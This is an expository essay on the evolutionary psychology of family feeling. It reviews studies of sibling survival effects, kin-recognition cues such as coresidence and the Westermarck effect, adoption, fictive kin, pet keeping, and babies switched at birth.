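An older sibling can eat food that a baby needs, or can carry the baby while their mother works. Which effect matters more should depend on the older child's age. Studies have generally found that babies are less likely to survive if they have more siblings close to them in age, and more likely to survive if they have siblings at least five years older.

Spa, Young and colleagues (2025), in *Age- and sex-dependent associations between the number of older siblings and early-life*, looked for both effects among 2,941 children born in two Swiss parishes between 1750 and 1870. About 73 per cent of the children lived to the age of five. The total number of older siblings made no clear difference to survival, but the number of certain kinds of older sibling did.

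| Older siblings alive at the birth | Survival with none | Survival with two |
|---|---|---|
| Brothers less than 5 years older (girls) | 82% | 69% |
| Brothers less than 5 years older (boys) | 77% | 77% |
| Sisters less than 5 years older (all children) | 78% | 84% |
| Brothers at least 5 years older (all children) | 78% | 82% (not statistically significant) |

Spa and colleagues suggest that parents protected their younger sons, but not their daughters, from the effects of having another boy to feed. Sons inherited the land in these parishes, so parents had a reason to favour them. The benefit of sisters close in age is harder to explain. If sisters helped by looking after the baby, those aged eight or ten should have helped more than those aged three, but the number of much older sisters made no difference.

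Some of these results may be due to chance, because the researchers compared many kinds of sibling and several effects were close to the threshold of significance. Harm from an older brother also needn't involve rivalry between the children, because a mother who has had several babies in quick succession may be in poor health when the next one arrives. The study included only full siblings whose parents had each married once, so it can't show whether half-siblings would have done one another more harm.

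## How people recognise their relatives

People cannot perceive genes, so to favour a full sister over a half-sister or a neighbour they must rely on cues to kinship. Researchers have tried to find out which cues guide family feeling, partly by studying cases in which the cues are misleading.

### A model of how siblings recognise each other

Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007), in *The architecture of human kin detection*, propose that the brain keeps an unconscious estimate, called a kinship index, of how closely related we are to each person we know well. A high value makes people more willing to help the person and more averse to sex with them. The aversion is useful because children whose parents are closely related more often inherit two copies of the same harmful gene variant. Children can't learn from experience which cues indicate a sibling, because they would already have to know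 who their siblings were to check a cue, so selection must have supplied the main ones.

The model has two cues for recognising siblings. The stronger is perinatal association, which means seeing one's own mother care for a newborn. Only the older of two siblings can use it, since the younger was not yet born when the older was an infant. The other cue is coresidence, the number of years two people live together while growing up. The model predicts that coresidence will matter when people lack the first cue, and matter little or not at all when they have it.

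Lieberman and colleagues tested this with questionnaires completed by more than 600 people. A group of 154 students reported how many favours they had done for each of their siblings in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to each one. Other participants rated or ranked how disgusting they would find sexual contact with a sibling, or ranked 19 acts, including sex between a brother and sister, by how wrong they thought they were. The table shows how strongly each answer correlated with the number of years participants had lived with a sibling.

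| Answer | Without perinatal association | With perinatal association |
|---|---|---|
| Help for the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Moral opposition to sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |
| Disgust, by ranking | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust, by rating (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |

People who had perinatal association with a sibling were generally willing to help them, however long the two had lived together. People without it were as willing only after living with the sibling for 14 to 18 years. Perinatal association therefore seems to override the length of coresidence instead of adding to it. Coresidence also didn't predict how generous people were in general, which counts against the idea that stable families produce kinder people.

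The measure of perinatal association is indirect. Students counted as having the cue if they had lived with the sibling from its birth and were certain that they shared a biological mother. They were not asked what they had seen, and the measure includes a belief about kinship. Age may also partly explain the override. If the age gap is large, a student who has lived with a younger brother since his birth will have spent fewer years with him, but the brother will also need more help, so the effects of less time together and greater need could cancel out.

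### Replications and half-siblings

Sznycer, De Smet and colleagues (2016), in *Coresidence Duration and Cues of Maternal Investment Regulate Sibling Altruism Across Cultures*, repeated the test of altruism with six samples. Five were of students in California, Hawaii, Belgium and Argentina. The sixth was from a village on the Caribbean island of Dominica, where people said how willing they would be to give a sibling half their payment for taking part, or to serve some of the sibling's prison sentence. In every sample except the Argentine one, coresidence correlated with altruism at between 0.35 and 0.63 for people without perinatal association, and had no reliable link with altruism for people with it. In Argentina the correlation for people without perinatal association was only 0.19, which could be due to chance. One of the two Californian samples may overlap with the 2007 sample, because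 the students' ages have the same range, mean and spread in both.

The pattern remained after adjusting for the age gap between siblings, although the adjustment assumed that the gap matters equally to older and younger siblings. Seeing one's father with the newborn made no difference, but the two parents were nearly always there together, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The most revealing results concern half-siblings. The scores below show how willing students were to help each kind of sibling, with 0 as the sample average. The first score is for California and Belgium, and the second is for California and Hawaii.

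| Relationship | *r* | Younger sibling | Older sibling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 1/2 | 0.25, 0.33 | 0.15, 0.10 |
| Half, same mother | 1/4 | 0.39, 0.20 | −0.21, −0.22 |
| Half, same father | 1/4 | −0.35, −0.49 | −0.52, −1.15 |
| Step | about 0 | −0.56, −0.67 | −0.84, −0.92 |

Students were about as willing to help a younger half-sibling with the same mother as a younger full sibling, though half-siblings are only half as closely related. As far as these samples can show, they were no more willing to help a younger half-sibling with the same father than a stepsibling. Relatedness alone would not produce this difference, because the two kinds of half-sibling are equally related. The cue of perinatal association explains it, since nearly all the students had this association with their mother's younger children and none had it with their father's. Help for older siblings roughly followed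 years of coresidence. In the first pair of samples, coresidence averaged 14 years for full siblings, 10 for the mother's other children, 4 for the father's and 2 for stepsiblings. However, the samples included only 47 younger half-siblings with the same mother, and people may simply like those they have lived with.

Other studies give less support to the model's account of sexual aversion. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* reports that women who had lived longer with a sister were more averse to inbreeding, but women who had lived longer with a brother were not, which is the reverse of what the model predicts. *Characteristics and risk factors for sibling incest* reports a survey of up to 1,849 people in which closeness in childhood was associated with less sibling incest, but not after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including disgust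 at sibling incest. In the model, closeness reduces incest by increasing that disgust, so the adjustment may have removed a real effect. But perinatal association had no detectable effect even before the adjustment.

### Unrelated children raised together

In 1891, the Finnish anthropologist Edward Westermarck suggested that people who live closely together from early childhood become averse to sex with each other. The best tests of this Westermarck effect involve unrelated children who were raised together, because they share a childhood as siblings do but are not genetic relatives.

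On Israeli kibbutzim (collective farming communities), children used to grow up in groups of about 15. They slept in a communal house from birth and saw their parents for a few hours each afternoon. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 marriages between people who had grown up in this system. The abstract of his 1971 paper, reproduced on PsychTable, reports no marriages within a peer group. Shor and Simchai (2009), in *Incest Avoidance, the Incest Taboo, and Social Cohesion*, report 14, but note that none of these couples had been together for all of their first six years. Those 14 marriages are 0.5 per cent of the total, compared with the roughly 4 per cent that Shepher calculated would be expected.

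That calculation is disputed. Shor (2015), in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim*, reports that John Hartung reanalysed the data and found the rate close to that expected given the number of other partners available. Most young people left for army service and met others there. Shepher also said that parents favoured marriages within the group, but several other observers described strong disapproval of sex between its members.

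Marriage records don't show what people felt, so Shor and Simchai interviewed 60 people who had spent at least their first six years in the same group. Fifty-three per cent had been attracted to at least one group member of the opposite sex, 43 per cent had been indifferent, and only two people described aversion. Yet only three reported consensual intercourse with a group member. Half said they had not wanted to damage the group, and ten said the others were like siblings.

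These interviews are strong evidence against a universal aversion, but they don't rule out a weaker attraction to peers than to outsiders. The typical interviewee had about six peers of the opposite sex, and being attracted to one of them was enough to be counted as attracted. Some of those who reported moderate attraction said they were more attracted to outsiders. Shor concedes that the study had no comparison group.

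In 2012 Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed 49 people from kibbutzim. Sznycer and colleagues cite the survey as evidence that being raised together increases altruism even between unrelated children. This evidence matters more for family care than the marriage figures do. According to Shor, men in the survey found sex with a female peer less appealing the longer they had lived with her, but women found sex with a male peer more appealing the longer they had lived with him.

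Taiwan provides a larger test. Some families there adopted a young girl and raised her as a future wife for their son, an arrangement the anthropologist Arthur Wolf calls a minor marriage. In a major marriage, the couple met on their wedding day. Wolf compared more than 14,000 marriages and found that major marriages produced 25 per cent more children, while minor marriages were 2.5 times as likely to end in divorce.

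Families also regarded minor marriages as inferior, and some treated the adopted girls badly, which could explain unhappy marriages even if growing up together had no effect. But Wolf found that the younger the girl was at adoption, the fewer children the couple had and the more likely they were to divorce, especially if she arrived before the age of three. Low status can't easily explain this difference, because it affected all minor marriages. Bad treatment might, since a girl adopted as a baby may have had a harder childhood than one adopted at eight. Minor marriages still produced more than four children on average, so any aversion the couples felt can't have been complete.

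In Lebanon, Justine McCabe found that marriages between a man and his father's brother's daughter, who had often grown up together, produced 23 per cent fewer children than other marriages and had four times the divorce rate. These couples were genetic relatives, so they are a less clean test than the Taiwanese couples.

Researchers disagree about whether the early years matter most. Lieberman and colleagues found that how long siblings lived together generally predicted their feelings better than the age at which they started. Luo (2011), in *Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?*, found stronger aversion among men within about three years of their sister's age, but only if they had not seen their mother caring for her as a newborn.

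### Faces that look like one's own

A man can't use perinatal association to identify his own child, because his wife will care for the baby whoever its father is. Resemblance could help him, and it could also help people recognise relatives they didn't grow up with.

Psychologists have used altered photographs to test whether people treat facial resemblance as a kinship cue. Lisa DeBruine blended each participant's face into a composite of other faces. Participants judged the result more trustworthy than the same composite blended with a stranger's face. In the title of her 2005 paper, she called such faces "Trustworthy but not lust-worthy", which is what one would expect if resemblance were a kinship cue. Other researchers have reported that people trust and cooperate more with lookalikes in games played for money.

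Giang, Bell and Buchner (2012), in *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?*, describe DeBruine's method as artificial because the faces in each choice differ only in whom they resemble. They had 58 German students decide whether to invest money with a series of partners. Some partners' faces were 40 per cent the student's own, and outside judges thought these faces looked more closely related to the student than real parents and children looked to each other. The students remembered the lookalikes better but didn't cooperate with them more, like them more or expect them to be more honest. Smiles and likeable faces had affected behaviour in an earlier version of the game, so the method could detect an effect of faces. If resemblance matters between strangers, it probably has little influence when people have other information.

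Fathers have more reason than mothers to look for resemblance in their children. Several teams, including Alvergne and colleagues, who studied families in Senegal, report that fathers invest more in children who resemble them. Fathers who love a child may see more of themselves in it, so outside judges are a better source than fathers' own ratings. In *The Effect of Perceived Parent–Child Facial Resemblance on Parents’ Trait Anxiety* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), 151 parents in Beijing rated how much their only child looked like them. Fathers gave an average of 8.0 out of 10 and mothers 6.4. Fathers who saw less resemblance were more anxious, while mothers' anxiety had no clear link with resemblance. Doubts about paternity might explain this, but anxious men may also be more likely to see their child as unlike them. The study didn't measure how well the fathers cared for the children.

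Babies do not look strikingly like their fathers, as one might expect them to if fathers reward resemblance. Bressan (2021), in *Blue Eyes Help Men Reduce the Cost of Cuckoldry*, reports that children resemble their mothers as much as their fathers. Judges who have to pick a newborn's parent from three adults are right at most about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. Resemblance becomes clearer as children grow.

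Bressan explains this by the risk to children whose father isn't the mother's husband. A man whose children were easy to recognise could avoid raising other men's, but other men could just as easily reject any he had fathered with their wives. On average, his gains and losses would cancel out. For babies, the risk could outweigh the benefit. Suppose husbands are the fathers of 95 per cent of their wives' babies. A gene that made babies look like their fathers would then reassure 19 husbands for every baby it exposed as another man's. Reassurance would help a baby little, since it raises a husband's expected relatedness only from 0.475 to 0.5, but a baby who was exposed could lose its provider or its life. The gene would do more harm than good if exposure harmed a baby more than 19 times as much as reassurance helped one. A baby may therefore do better to look like nobody in particular, even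 though its father would benefit from knowing.

### Mothers and newborns

A woman who has just given birth does not need such clues. Among her ancestors, a mother who became attached to the newborn she held and nursed would almost always have been attached to her own child. Lieberman and colleagues regard this early contact as the basis on which mother and child come to recognise each other and older children identify their siblings.

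Ewes give birth in flocks, where lambs can soon walk and get mixed up. A ewe learns her own lamb's smell shortly after the birth and then drives other lambs away. A human newborn stays where its mother puts it, so there was less selection for such an exclusive attachment. Similarly, noddies nest in trees and never needed to recognise their chicks. Some women love their baby at once, while others take days or weeks. If contact creates the attachment, a woman should be able to bond just as deeply with a baby she didn't bear, as many adoptive mothers do.

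### Being told who one's relatives are

People also learn who their relatives are from conversation. Sznycer and colleagues doubt that this is the main way people identify close family. Words such as "aunt" cover both a mother's sister and an uncle's wife, who is usually not a genetic relative. A mother has a reason to mislead her children, because she gains if they treat half-siblings as full ones. And many animals recognise kin without language.

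These are good reasons to think that language didn't replace older cues, but weaker reasons to think that people ignore what they're told about kinship. Nobody saw their own grandmother care for their mother as a newborn. A man who has never met his cousins in another village can know about them only from other people. Selection could have favoured people who combined what they heard with what they saw.

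The evidence that beliefs about relatedness matter is stronger for altruism than for sexual aversion. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis?*, found that these beliefs had no effect on opposition to incest once they controlled for coresidence. The 2007 study found that coresidence predicted sexual aversion to older siblings better than beliefs did. For altruism towards older siblings, however, its supplement gives the opposite result. Students' beliefs about the relationship correlated with altruism at 0.29 when coresidence was held constant, while coresidence correlated with it at only 0.12 when beliefs were held constant. Sznycer and colleagues also found that stated relatedness predicted altruism independently of both cues.

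This could mean that people help someone partly because they know that person is a sibling. But people are nearly always right about who their siblings are, so an unmeasured cue, such as resemblance, could produce the same result. Custom could too, if people feel they owe more to a "real" brother.

Stepsiblings help to separate kinship cues from beliefs about kinship, because people know they are unrelated. In 22 pairs of stepsiblings or adoptive siblings in the 2007 study, students were more altruistic towards the older sibling the longer they had lived together. This suggests that living together creates family feeling even when people know they are unrelated, though ordinary friendship would also grow over time.

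Beliefs seem to matter more in other cases. Trinidadian stepfathers were hostile even to children they had known from birth. According to Shor, kibbutz members condemned sex between a brother and sister much more strongly than sex between two classmates, although classmates had spent more of their childhood together. *Opposition to Inbreeding Between Close Kin Reflects Inclusive Fitness Costs* similarly finds that people's choices about which inbreeding to avoid closely follow relatedness, but it couldn't determine whether custom or an evolved mechanism produced those choices.

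## Adoption, fictive kin and pets

People also spend years caring for unrelated children, comrades and animals. Sahlins thought adoption alone refuted kin selection, because in some Pacific societies many children grow up with someone other than their closest relatives.

### Adoption among relatives in Oceania

In 1980 the anthropologist Joan Silk reviewed ethnographies of Pacific island societies and found that most adopters were close relatives of the child. Parents with large families gave children to relatives who had few or none, and adopted children tended to inherit less land than the adopters' own children. Schneider cited adoption as a difficulty for the idea that kinship rests on blood. Marshall (2008), in the *Preface* to a journal issue on Pacific adoption, replies that Schneider may have ignored how many of these adoptions are between blood relatives.

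Kin selection predicts that people will prefer to raise related children when other things are equal, but it doesn't rule out raising unrelated ones. Selection favours taking in a niece or grandchild if the child gains more than four times as much fitness as the adopter loses. Childless people can meet this condition most easily because they have no children of their own to deprive. Damas (1983) found in *Demography and Kinship as Variables of Adoption in the Carolines* that the frequency of adoption on Pingelap, an atoll in the Caroline Islands, followed the rate of childlessness.

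Silk's finding explains the adopter's behavior better than the spouse's. If a couple adopts the husband's niece, his wife usually has no genetic stake in the child she is feeding. The finding also doesn't prove that adopters prefer kin. In a small village, most of the children a person knows may be relatives, so even people indifferent to relatedness would mostly adopt relatives. To show a preference, researchers would have to compare the children people adopted with those they could have adopted but didn't.

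In more recent fieldwork, relatives again did most of the caring. Brandl, Emmott and Mace (2023), in *Adoption, Fostering, and Parental Absence in Vanuatu*, surveyed the households of 282 children aged 3 to 11. Forty-eight of the children lived with neither parent, and relatives were looking after 42 of them. Relatives were raising 37 of the 39 children in informal foster care but only five of the nine adopted children. Unlike Silk, Brandl and colleagues found no sign that parents were sending children to live elsewhere to reduce large families. In 34 cases the parents had separated, left to find work, or both.

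Brandl and colleagues also asked teachers how often children returned reading homework, which an adult had to sign. Eight of the 20 children who lived with neither parent rarely or never returned it, compared with nine of the 59 who lived with both. But similar proportions returned it often or always, at 60 and 64 per cent respectively. Most of the children who had left home because of a crisis, such as abuse or their parents' separation, seldom returned the homework, while most of those whose parents had gone away to work returned it regularly. The crisis behind a move may therefore matter more than how closely the carer is related to the child.

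Evidence from Taiwan is harder to fit to kin selection. Families there adopted some girls to marry their sons later, in what are called minor marriages, and others for different reasons. Adopters should have looked after the future wives best, since these girls would bear the family's grandchildren. Mattison, Seabright and colleagues (2018), in *Adopted daughters and adopted daughters-in-law in Taiwan*, found that both groups were less likely to die than biological daughters, and that the advantage was greater for the girls adopted for other reasons. Parents who favoured sons may have neglected their biological daughters, or adopters may have picked healthy girls.

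### Adoption by strangers

*Do parents favor their adoptive or biological children* (Segal, Li and colleagues, 2015) reports that 59 per cent of recently adopted children in the United States were unrelated to their adopters. Discover's *The Adoption Paradox* reports Dawkins's view that adopters lose twice in Darwinian terms, because they add to someone else's reproduction without increasing their own.

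Infertility only partly explains why people adopt unrelated children. Most adoptive parents have trouble conceiving, as Frost (2009) notes in *Adoption and parental investment*, so they may give up few children of their own by adopting. But a couple who can't have children would do more for their inclusive fitness by spending the same money and time on nieces and nephews.

Adoptive parents don't seem to invest less in their children than biological parents do. Hamilton, Cheng and Powell (2007), in *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents*, used a national American survey of children in kindergarten and first grade to compare couples who had adopted with other families. The adoptive parents invested more, for example by being more involved with the child's school. Segal and colleagues explain that this was partly because adopters were richer and better educated. After adjustment for these differences,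 adoptive parents invested about as much overall as biological parents, though they still did more of some things with their children, such as playing games.

Adjusting for income doesn't make adoptive and biological parents alike. Agencies screen adopters, and those who put up with it must want a child badly, whereas some biological parents never planned to have one. Adopters may therefore be more devoted than the average parent, even if the lack of a genetic tie reduces their devotion somewhat.

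Comparing children in the same family avoids much of this problem. Kyle Gibson (2009) surveyed parents who had at least one adopted and one genetic child over the age of 22, and 126 of the 300 surveys came back. Every significant difference in investment favoured the adopted child. Parents were more likely to have provided adopted children with preschool, private tutors, summer school, cars, rent and loans. The adopted children had finished fewer years of school and were more likely to have been through a divorce, an arrest or treatment for addiction or mental illness. Gibson concluded that parents gave them more because they needed more.

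Under Hamilton's rule, greater need would explain the extra help only if the children were related to their parents, since a larger benefit multiplied by zero relatedness is still zero. These parents apparently responded to an adopted child's need as they would to a genetic child's. But paying for a tutor or a flat is a sign of trouble as well as devotion. Dienekes (2009), in *parental investment on adopted children*, suggests that genetic differences between parents and adopted children might make their relationship harder, which could cause some of the trouble. Parents who had favoured their genetic children may also have been less willing to return the survey.

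In the American Time Use Survey from 2007 to 2018, however, parents with both adopted and biological children spent less time each day with the adopted ones. Differences in spending on children were smaller. In census data on such families, 90 per cent of the children had parents who sent either all or none of their children to private school. Parents who sent only some chose the adopted ones less often.

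Segal and colleagues compared how parents rated each child in pairs of "virtual twins", unrelated children of nearly the same age raised together. In 41 of the 135 pairs, one child was adopted and the other was the parents' own. Parents rated the adopted child higher on unfavourable traits but no lower on favourable ones. The ratings might reflect bias or real differences between the children. The biological children also had higher IQ scores, which don't depend on a parent's opinion.

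Embryo donation separates genes from the wish for a child more cleanly. The mother gives birth to a baby unrelated to either parent. Couples who conceive by ordinary IVF want a child just as much, but are related to their baby. Segal and colleagues cite an analysis of 21 embryo-donation families that found no difference in parenting quality between the two groups. They also cite research in which IVF mothers were warmer than adoptive mothers. If both results hold, pregnancy and early contact may matter more to a mother's warmth than shared genes do, but 21 families are too few to rule out a modest effect of relatedness.

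Gibson attributes the contrast with stepchildren, who are just as unrelated to the adults raising them, to the adopters' wish to become parents.

### Fictive kin

Anthropologists use the term fictive kin for people who treat one another as relatives but are not related by birth or marriage. Soldiers call their comrades brothers, and nuns call one another sister and call their superior mother. Some fictive kin make sacrifices that few people would make for a real cousin. A monk gives up having children, and a soldier may die to save a comrade he met a year ago.

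The anthropologist Hector Qirko argues that organisations which ask members to sacrifice their lives or their chance to have children imitate kinship cues. They recruit people young, separate them from their families, house them together, dress them alike and teach them to use family terms. Qirko applied the idea to celibate religious orders and later to groups that organise suicide attacks. On this account, the recruit's evolved response to siblings is unchanged, but the organisation triggers it with people who are not siblings.

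These practices have other uses, however. Uniforms help soldiers recognize their own side, and barracks are a cheap way to house them. Recruits also meet as adults instead of growing up together like siblings. Lieberman and colleagues' model implies that if comrades registered as siblings, they would also become averse to sex with one another. Armies with mixed-sex units generally need rules about relationships between soldiers, which suggests that no strong aversion develops.

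*Increased Self-Sacrificing Behavior in Favor of Fictive Kin Compared to Non-Kin*, a thesis, reports that people sacrificed more for fictive kin in a computer game that used digitally blended photographs. This is some support for Qirko, though a game can't show what people would do if their lives were at risk. Other researchers, who have studied groups ranging from Libyan insurgents to Brazilian football hooligans, think shared ordeals such as combat or painful rituals make people feel at one with their group. People who feel this may use the word "brother" because it is their strongest word for loyalty.

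On the nurture view, calling these ties fictive assumes what is in dispute, that real kinship comes from birth. *Making kin* (1995) describes how people in Zumbagua, in the Andes of Ecuador, become a child's parents by feeding and caring for it over a long period. Marshall finds a similar idea across the Pacific, where food takes the place of blood in making people kin. The Hawaiian word for adoption, *hanai*, also means to feed. People in these places aren't pretending that the child was born to them, and an explanation of what they feel they owe the child naturally starts with their own account of what makes a parent. But that account doesn't explain why adopters in the Pacific so often adopt a niece rather than a stranger's child.

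### Pets

People know their pets are not relatives, yet they buy them medical care, grieve for them and sometimes push them around in strollers. In *Why Do People Love Their Pets*, Archer (1997) treats this as an evolutionary problem, because resources spent on another species should in theory reduce the owner's fitness. He argues that pets take advantage of responses that evolved for human relationships, especially with children. In *Reigning cats and dogs*, he adds that pets have flourished as a result, and that attached owners will keep caring for an animal even when their human relatives could make better use of the resources. Pets would then benefit from much the same kind of weakness that cuckoos exploit in their hosts.

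The ethologist Konrad Lorenz identified a likely trigger in 1943. He proposed that babies' large foreheads, large, low-set eyes and bulging cheeks make adults want to look after them. Puppies and kittens share these features. Stewart-Williams's *In Case You Missed It* points out that adult animals with baby-like faces, such as flat-faced cats, also charm people, much more than pointy-faced opossums do. In an experiment described in Scientific American's *Why Do We Have Pets*, students worked faster and more skilfully with tweezers after seeing cute baby animals. The result suggests that such faces make people more careful, but it doesn't show that they make people willing to look after an animal for years.

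Attraction to babylike faces also can't explain why people keep tarantulas and salamanders. The biologist E. O. Wilson proposed a broader tendency to pay attention to living things, which he called biophilia. This could account for an interest in tarantulas, but it is too broad to predict well which animals people will love and which they will only watch. Some animals are also useful because they guard the house or catch mice, so keeping them may never have reduced fitness much.

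*Biology Culture and the Origins of Pet Keeping* (2015) argues that no account of pet keeping as an adaptation or a by-product can explain why it varies so much between societies and periods. Dog breeds go in and out of fashion in the United States, which suggests that people copy one another's choices. The article accepts that parental urges and a liking for infant features make it easier for people to become attached to animals. It is therefore compatible with a modest version of Archer's account, in which people can love a puppy because of evolved responses, but how likely they are to own one depends on custom.

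### Whether misfiring can be tested

The three views explain these cases differently.

| Case | Proxy view | Tracking view | Nurture view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relatives adopt | Familiar children in need arouse parental love, and most of them are kin | Adopters raise their inclusive fitness | Care creates the tie, and custom obliges relatives to give it |
| Strangers adopt | A dependent child arouses the same love, whatever the parents know | A costly mistake that should be rare, or a last resort for the infertile | As expected, since care makes people parents |
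| Fictive kin | Shared life imitates kinship cues | Loyalty should weaken as the cost rises, unless the group rewards the helper's family | Real kinship |
| Pets | Infant features arouse parental care | Pets should be useful, or get only what relatives don't need | An animal that people feed and live with becomes one of the family |

The clearest evidence against the view that evolved motives track inclusive fitness is that people adopt unrelated children and pamper pets. Most people who adopt unrelated children have first tried to have biological children, which supports the view. But they may have done so because they wanted to experience pregnancy or found adoption slow and expensive, not because they cared about genes.

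Defenders of evolutionary explanations often say that in such cases an evolved motive is misfiring, meaning that it responds to its usual cue in the wrong situation. Critics object that this makes the theory impossible to refute, because love for a biological daughter counts as confirmation while love for an adopted daughter or a pet counts only as a misfire.

The objection succeeds against some uses of the idea. Segal and colleagues compare two models, one in which parents favour their biological children and one in which adopters compensate for the lack of a biological tie. When parents rated adopted children higher on unfavourable traits, they took this as support for kin selection, and when ratings of favourable traits were equal, they took it as support for compensation. Unless researchers say beforehand when each model should apply, they can explain any result by choosing between the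 two after seeing the data.

An explanation is easier to disprove if it names the cue that triggers care. If infant features trigger care, people should do more for a baby-faced animal than for an equally familiar and useful one without such a face. If pregnancy and early contact create a mother's attachment, a woman should love a child from a donated embryo as much as she would love her genetic child, even though she knows the child is unrelated to her. The second prediction has so far held up in a small test.

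A misfire also has to be an error that could have persisted under selection. Suppose that four in five of the orphans an ancestral woman met were nieces or grandchildren, and the fifth was a stranger's child. If she took in any orphan, her average relatedness to them would be 0.2, so selection would favour the habit when the orphan's gain in fitness was more than five times her own loss. If she took in only relatives, the gain would have to be more than four times her loss. Taking in any orphan therefore does only slightly worse, but if most orphans had been strangers' children, selection should have made people much more selective. Researchers could check how many of the orphans that living foragers meet are their relatives.

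Such errors don't depend on modern conditions. *Two wild female bonobos adopted infants from a different social group* reports that one of the females, Marie, carried and nursed the adopted infant along with her own two-year-old. Maternal care can therefore extend to an outsider in the wild, without adoption agencies or any belief about what makes a mother. Marie groomed her own young more often than the adopted infant, which shows that a mother who accepts an outsider may still favour her own.

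## Whether family love is a proxy or partly a concern for relatedness itself

People who adopt a stranger's child show that love doesn't require relatedness, but they may still care whether a child is genetically theirs. To infer anything about evolved motives from such love, we have to distinguish four claims.

| Claim | What the evidence on families does to it |
|---|---|
| People care about some things that have nothing to do with fitness | Leaves it untouched, since we can't learn why a man likes music from how he treats his cousins |
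| People care about things that were correlated with fitness, such as the children they raise | Supports it |
| People care to some degree about relatedness itself | Fits it, but doesn't establish it |
| People aim to maximise inclusive fitness | Refutes it |

A woman could love music, love her children, and also care a little that they are her descendants. These motives are compatible with each other but not with the claim that she maximises inclusive fitness, because a maximiser would value music and children only as means to that end. A maximiser would also give a kidney to a second cousin whenever doing so increased her inclusive fitness, and wouldn't raise a stranger's child while she had nieces who needed the money.

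### Why ordinary families can't settle the question

Suppose that a person's willingness to help a relative equals

*aK* + *bR*

Here *K* is the strength of the kinship cues, such as years of living together, and *R* is how closely related the helper believes the two of them are. The coefficient *b* is zero if family love is purely a proxy and positive if people partly value relatedness itself. In an ordinary family the cues match the beliefs, so *K* equals *R* and the formula becomes (*a* + *b*)*R*. A woman with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 will then treat every relative exactly as a woman with *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 0.3 does, so we can't infer *b* from their behaviour, however closely it tracks relatedness. The two women will behave differently only when *K* and *R* differ.

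| Child | *K* | *R* | Pure proxy (*b* = 0) | Partly values relatedness (*b* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her own, raised from birth | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Raised from birth, then found to be unrelated | 1/2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Her own, but never met | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.15 |

Actual genes don't appear in the formula, because people can respond only to what they perceive or believe. While a baby switch remains secret, it shows what the cues can do alone. Discovering the switch changes *R* but not *K*, as a test of *b* requires. The test is rarely clean, because learning that a child is unrelated often brings other bad news, such as a wife's affair. People may also really value relatedness because their society taught them to, in which case natural selection needn't have given them that value directly.

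### Babies switched at birth

When a hospital sends a baby home with the wrong parents, the child is unrelated to them even though neither parent has been unfaithful. In *Twins Switched at Birth*, Segal (2018) reviewed the nine known pairs of twins separated by such mistakes. Usually one twin grew up with an unrelated child whom everyone believed to be the other twin.

Parents whose babies had been switched became deeply attached to the children they raised. Dulce Hernández, a Puerto Rican mother who had breastfed her newborn twins, felt that one of the babies she later collected was unfamiliar, but a nurse told her that babies change all the time. She raised the child for a year and a half before the families exchanged the girls. Years later, she and her husband still found it traumatic to have given up the girl they had raised. In Switzerland, a judge sent two boys back to their genetic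 families after six years, and Segal reports that the surviving relatives have never fully recovered.

Twins from three of the pairs rated how close they felt to each sibling. Most felt close to their genetic twin when they met and grew closer over time, but most felt slightly closer to the sibling they had grown up with. In interviews, though, they described an easier rapport with their genetic twin. In an earlier Minnesota study, twins raised apart felt closer to their newly found twin than to the unrelated siblings they had grown up with.

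This quick rapport could be a response to relatedness or to how unusually alike identical twins are. Two young Canadians, Brent and George, were friends for a year before they suspected that they were brothers, so a belief that they were related can't explain their friendship. Their similar personalities can explain it, since they shared a taste for grunge music, sports statistics and unusual films, and facial resemblance may have helped as a kinship cue. If relatedness itself drew twins together, identical twins, whose relatedness is 1, should feel much closer than fraternal twins, whose relatedness is 1/2. The identical twins in Minnesota remembered their twin as more familiar at the first meeting than the fraternal twins did, but the differences in closeness weren't statistically significant.

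Some parents who learn that their baby was switched at birth keep the child they have raised. The Institute for Family Studies' *The tension at the heart of adoption* describes two French families who met, spent time together and agreed not to exchange their daughters. Two girls switched in Virginia also stayed where they were. Attachment Parenting International's *Girls Switched at Birth Are Happy Where They Are* reports that both were glad of this at 18.

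These decisions don't rule out a partial concern for relatedness. In the table, the woman who partly values relatedness still feels more for the child she raised (0.35) than for the one she never met (0.15). One of the French mothers looked for her genetic daughter, which is better evidence of such a concern. If only cues mattered, a child she hadn't seen since its first days should mean little to her. But she had carried that child for nine months, and she might have wanted to know that the girl was safe without caring about her genes.

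Siblings separated at birth who search for each other are more informative, because they were not bonded by pregnancy or a shared childhood. Tengrinews' *Japanese switched at birth would like to 'roll back clock'* describes a man switched in Tokyo in 1953, whose three genetic siblings traced him through hospital records. One brother told him that they had about 20 years left to live and should make up for lost time. The man cried for months over photographs of the parents he had never met.

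People can search for their genetic parents without loving the family that raised them any less. Japan Today's *Tokyo government ordered to search for biological parents* (2025) quotes a 67-year-old man who wants to find his genetic parents but feels only gratitude to the mother who raised him. He hopes she will meet her own birth child. Such stories fit a positive *b*, but newspapers seldom report on people who learn of a switch and do nothing about it.

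### Embryos in the wrong womb

When babies are switched in a hospital, the baby each woman carried is also her genetic child. Fertility clinics have separated pregnancy from genetic parenthood by mistakenly implanting another couple's embryo. Prince, McGee and colleagues (2026), in *In vitro fertilisation mix-ups and contested parenthood*, describe a 2021 American lawsuit in which two couples agreed to swap their infants. Each woman gave up the baby she had given birth to in return for her genetic child, whom the other woman had carried.

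The swap is hard to explain if *b* is zero, because pregnancy, birth and early care all favoured the baby each couple already had. It makes sense if *b* is large, or if *b* is modest and the cues are still weak after a few months. But the couples may have had other reasons to swap. American courts had ruled for the genetic parents in every such case since 2000, so a couple who refused might have lost the baby anyway. Each couple had also gone through IVF to have a child from their own embryo, and might have felt that the clinic had taken that child from them.

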